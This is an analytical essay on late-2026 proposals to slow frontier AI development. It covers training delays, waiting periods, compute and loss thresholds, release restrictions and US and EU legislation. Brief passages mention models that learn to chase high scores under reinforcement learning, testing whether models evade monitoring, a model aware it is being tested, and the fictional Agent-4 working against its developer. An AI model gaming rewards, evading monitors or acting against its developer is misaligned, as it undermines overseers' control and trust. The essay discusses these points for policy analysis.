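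In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for US legislation. Under the first three, companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside the companies. The fourth would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the fifth would limit the pace of frontier development more generally.

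The last two directly concern pace. The testing principle could also affect it, because Amodei would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. On pace more broadly, he prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

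### What Anthropic's own limits achieve

Anthropic has also adopted two limits of its own. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing.

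As an experiment, Anthropic is also waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. It may use the model for safety and security research during that time.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements once training begins. Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time, while in the AI Futures Project's model it makes up for nearly all of it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities are postponed.

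In Gan's scenario, a month's delay at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. At that rate, a delay of two or three days would lower it by about a quarter of a point. The people Anthropic moved to safety and security may well matter more than the delay, and Anthropic could have moved them without delaying anything.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated their effect on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives. Lifland estimated their effect on two earlier milestones.

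| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also depend on companies applying the wait throughout the takeoff. Even then, the 60-day wait gains about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. During each wait, research continues with the best older model, which is only slightly behind.

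### Why training compute is a poor measure of pace

A limit on pace requires a way to measure how fast AI is improving. Regulators have often used the number of operations (basic calculations) used to train a model, with 10^26 as a common threshold. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than this, in many cases far fewer.

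*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, but at this rate the change would offset only about 15 months of progress.

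A compute threshold can also miss dangerous behaviour in existing systems. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

None of this is a strong argument against limiting the total compute a company uses for capability research, because companies need large amounts of compute to run experiments, generate data and discover the better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

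### Limits on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure: pretraining loss, or the related measure perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower value means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

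The loss captures some of the algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses, and researchers can measure it before the later stages of training. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

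| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A lower limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable.

Kaplan also worries that companies could manipulate the measure. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it look worse, for instance by changing how the last part of pretraining works. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity even if it were otherwise extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

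A limit on the loss might also make models more dangerous, because companies would rely more on reinforcement learning. If that training rewards the wrong behaviour, a model may learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developer wants. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

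Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on the loss would help. They think its main weakness is that companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. The companies could then advance very quickly when the limit ended, or thieves could steal the algorithms before then. Compute shares and waiting periods have similar problems, since companies could move the compute back or start using the better models all at once.

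### What outsiders would have to see

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add broad capability scores measured once all training is finished. He would also test whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would examine models the company hasn't released, and waiting periods would give them time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds compute allocation to these measurements, which regulators would need to see to enforce the AI Futures Project's compute shares.

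Access to unreleased models makes a large difference to estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, Fable 5.2. METR had access to internal data when it estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

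The public can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to give evaluators more access than the public. But evaluators don't always get the access companies promise. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

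Even with complete access, a speed limit on capability would be hard to define. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI capability in equal units, as degrees do for temperature. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many tests into a single scale and finds that it can detect rapid accelerations. The combined scale helps to compare models, but it doesn't establish that a rise from 170 to 180 represents as much improvement as a rise from 180 to 190.

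Lewis's objection is serious for a rule that would halve the rate of progress. It matters less for a capability threshold, which requires only judging whether a model exceeds it. A rule based on a model's age avoids the problem almost entirely.

### Slowing down with or without China

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted development. It adds that the US lead might even grow if the US used the time to protect its models from theft.

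A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement between countries, which are harder to inspect than companies. A government could hide chips or tamper with its own data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware to verify what chips are doing, such as devices that monitor network traffic. Without such preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their advanced chips for a time to reassure each other.

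Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* also gives a leader that halts only about a year, so if verification takes longer than that to develop, the US has to start developing it before slowing down. IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to do this.

Both governments have shown more interest in exchanging information than in slowing down. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on capability growth.

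### Who should set the pace, and is it slow enough?

Many people object to letting AI companies decide how fast to develop AI. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide this, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Amodei says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, which is why he wants legislation.

His company's delay illustrates the difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can verify the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. But it still decides for itself when security is good enough to continue.

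Others consider these measures much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with older models.

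Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Better verification of a pause could address the concern about rivals, but it wouldn't settle whether the benefits of continuing are worth the remaining risk.

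## Rules on the release and use of AI systems

Several times in 2026, a company or the US government restricted who could use a finished AI model while development of new models continued. These cases show what a release rule can do when the pace of development stays about the same.

### Anthropic's restricted models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners, among them Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco according to ITPro, could look for and repair such flaws before criminals had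 a similar tool.

The restriction lowered the risk of misuse by keeping the model from most attackers and giving defenders a head start. But a developer can only restrict a model that it can also protect from theft, and suspected Chinese hackers reportedly gained access to this one.

Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, withholding it deprived the public of more than a hacking tool. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. It is uncertain how much the public missed. InfoQ (2026) quoted a sceptic who said nobody knew whether the model was good or cost-effective at anything besides finding flaws. Others wondered whether the announcement was marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 over safety concerns.

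Nothing suggests that the restriction slowed development. Anthropic said it would use what it learned from the model in future Claude releases, and it had a successor ready about two months later.

That successor came out on June 9 in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. *Behold Mythos!* explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about a high-risk subject such as biology or cybersecurity, the safeguards block the model's response, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 then because it had become more confident in these safeguards.

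The Fable 5 safeguards take effect in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic figures reported in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*. In the other sessions, users should get the full performance of Mythos 5. The two-month restriction on Mythos Preview withheld about 17 percent of a year's use from the public. If all sessions are equally valuable, a full year of the Fable 5 safeguards withholds less than a third as much, even if the weaker model's answers in the affected sessions are worth nothing.

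Sessions aren't equally valuable, though. A filter on biology affects medical researchers far more than people who want help with a spreadsheet, and much of the benefit people hope for from AI is in medicine. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for approved partners and planned to lift those on biology for selected researchers. Such exemptions reduce the lost benefit, but they make access depend on the company's approval.

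The filter gives up little use of the technology and targets the most dangerous requests, which makes it close to the inexpensive first safety measures that Shulman and Thornley have in mind. How much risk it removes depends on how many dangerous requests get past it. A low rate of blocked sessions doesn't measure that, because a filter that missed every attack would also block few sessions.

By late November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists this pause among the company's voluntary measures, separately from the delay in training its next model. The pause suggests that the filters Anthropic considered good enough in June were too weak for the models it had built since.

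Customers can still use the older models, so they lose only the improvement. Anthropic's researchers can use the new models, though they must wait 14 days before using them for capabilities research. The pause therefore barely slows development, and the gap between the best internal and public models will grow until the pause ends. Its end depends on better filters rather than a fixed date, which at least gives the company a reason to improve them.

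### Three government interventions

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up what Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", according to Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*. The government would also oversee who those partners are. Its review could come before even a limited release like Project Glasswing.

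A 30-day review before release delays a developer only briefly, and may not delay it at all if the developer runs its own tests during the same month. The review could reveal ways the model might be misused, or give operators of power grids and hospitals time to prepare. It doesn't stop the developer from using the model to build the next one in the meantime.

The second intervention was compulsory. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. Anthropic withdrew the models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and restored them on July 1.

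Nobody outside the government can say how much risk this removed. Users, including Americans, lost 19 days' use of the models, although the order concerned foreigners. A company that sells over the internet can't easily check the nationality of everyone who logs in, so a rule about some users may in practice restrict all of them. If the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, it restricted internal use too and could have slowed research a little.

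In the third case, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This again delayed the benefits for most customers, but not the company's research. A request is a poor model for a lasting rule, because a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the officials, and a less cooperative company could refuse.

### Misuse and loss of control

All these restrictions were better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control inside a developer. Criminals need access to a model to misuse it, and release rules determine who has access. But a model could escape its developer's control without being released to customers.

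The attack on Hugging Face happened only weeks after the government's request about GPT-5.6. Most of the agents' activity came from a different model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

In June, Amodei called for a power to block or reverse releases (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His proposal has the same limitation. In a LessWrong discussion started by Amadori, one participant objected that the proposal missed models used only inside a company, such as Agent-4, an AI in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* that works against its developer while helping with the company's research. Amodei's later principles do cover training and internal use.

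Release rules can still reduce the risk of loss of control. Customers run AI agents on millions of computers, often with less supervision than a developer's own staff would provide, so keeping an unreliable agent off the market prevents some accidents. A required pre-release test may also expose a training fault that the developer can correct in its next model. But the test comes late if the developer has already used the model internally for months.

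### How long a restriction protects

Restricting the release of the leading model stops working when people can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The usual alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) so that anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards.

Suppose a rule restricts the leading model for L months, and open-weight models match that model after m months. The rule then protects people for L or m months, whichever is shorter. If L is longer than m, the rule still withholds the leading model's benefits from law-abiding users after m months, even though attackers can use an open-weight model.

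The value of those months depends on how long the danger would otherwise last. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare and begin at once. Without the rule, people are exposed for D months. If the rule lasts at least m months, they are exposed for only D − m months, or not at all if m is larger than D. The table assumes a constant hazard during exposure and compares software flaws that take a year to repair with a biological danger that takes 20 years to defend against. Both periods are illustrative.

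| Gap to open-weight models | Exposure avoided, software flaws | Exposure avoided, biological danger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 1% |
| 6.5 months | 54% | 3% |
| 13.5 months | 100% | 6% |

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so ChinaTalk's estimate that China is six to seven months behind the United States is a reasonable but rough guide to how far open-weight models trail the leading models. A developer may publish a model's weights some time after finishing it, or never, and open models may catch up faster in hacking than in other skills. Willison thought the restriction on Mythos Preview was necessary and expected similar capabilities to appear elsewhere before long.

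On that estimate, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared around October 2026. Anthropic ended the full restriction in June and relied on the Fable 5 safeguards for the months in between. That was sensible if the safeguards work, because the public got most of the benefits while attackers still had to wait.

The calculation also assumes that defenders have the model during the restriction. Otherwise they cannot use it to find the flaws, and the same year of exposure may begin m months later. Project Glasswing was valuable largely because it gave the model to people who could repair software. Most biological dangers have no comparable repair, so a half-year head start helps much less against them.

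Release rules can themselves lengthen the gap, towards ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months, if they make it harder for Chinese developers to learn from American models. One way they learn is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is among the uses that make Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, so the filter that stops attackers may also slow competitors.

A government could also restrict open-weight models, but it has to act before publication because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An American law also can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Longer-term protection from misuse therefore requires either an agreement between countries or defences that work against people who have the model.

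### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but the proposal did not change these dates.

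All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Such a model's provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold.

The Act regulates release and use much more than development. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a model that a company uses only internally generally doesn't count as being on the market. But a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which may be during training. Under the voluntary code of practice, companies should also assess the risks before release.

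No European official has to approve a model before its release, though the Commission can later order its withdrawal. The duties have no direct effect on the pace of development. If they lead a company to withhold a model from Europe, Europeans lose its benefits, but the company can still use it in research.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress in early December 2026 would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they regulate beyond release.

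| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No general approval; emergency orders can stop it | Requires approval first | Models must meet federal standards; government can block release |
| Testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Internal use | Companies must assess it; emergency orders can stop it | Main requirement applies at release | Tests before internal deployment |
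| Growth of capabilities | No standing limit | No standing limit | Regulator can set limits |
| Status, December 4 | In committee, under revision | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave most decisions to the companies. A large developer would have to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. "Catastrophic risk" here covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than human extinction.

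The largest developers would also hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether each developer's safeguards make the expected benefits of its models larger than their catastrophic risks. Jones tries to make this comparison for extinction, as do Growiec and Prettner, and their answers are very different. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree completely about the same model.

The bill's strongest power is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. An assessor who discovers such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. These orders could slow development, but only in an emergency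 and for one company's model at a time.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether Section 8 would have prevented the export-control order against Anthropic, because the government cited national security without specifying the danger.

The threshold is a more serious weakness. The July text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which some frontier models no longer need, and it lets the regulator raise that number but not lower it. The emergency power would be of little use if it didn't apply to the most capable models.

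Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. It would give companies a known procedure in place of requests and sudden orders. Of the three, it is the clearest example of a rule about strictness.

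The SAFE AI Act covers both decisions. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal or external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where a company's own test caused the damage.

The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast capabilities grow or how much of certain inputs companies use to develop them. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because capabilities are hard to measure. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

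Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which is the length of the takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's estimates. If such a takeoff began on the day the bill became law, most of the rules would take effect as it ended. But the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

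Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That effect would conflict with Amodei's public demand for a power to block releases. His principles of late November are considerably stricter than the draft as Hashim describes it.

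Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would limit what companies may build, regardless of who uses the system.

### Prospects in Washington and California

None of the three bills was law on December 4. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing. Instead, his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published the outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was still unavailable on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte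 has not formally signed on to the revised bill.

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the chances of a vote, but the majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

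California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as Tam sets out in *United States*. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These state laws mostly produce information, which can reveal a reason to hold a model back, but they don't require a regulator to approve a model before its release.

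California may soon do more. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended letting the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and place independent evaluators over every major AI company. The state could also cap the computing power that a company devotes to having AI do AI research, which would directly limit the pace of development. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that such limits must be in place within nine months, because AI may be able to do nearly all the work of building its successors as soon as summer 2027. The legislature returns on December 7, and the next governor has promised to follow through. Wiblin expects the courts to be the main threat to the plan.
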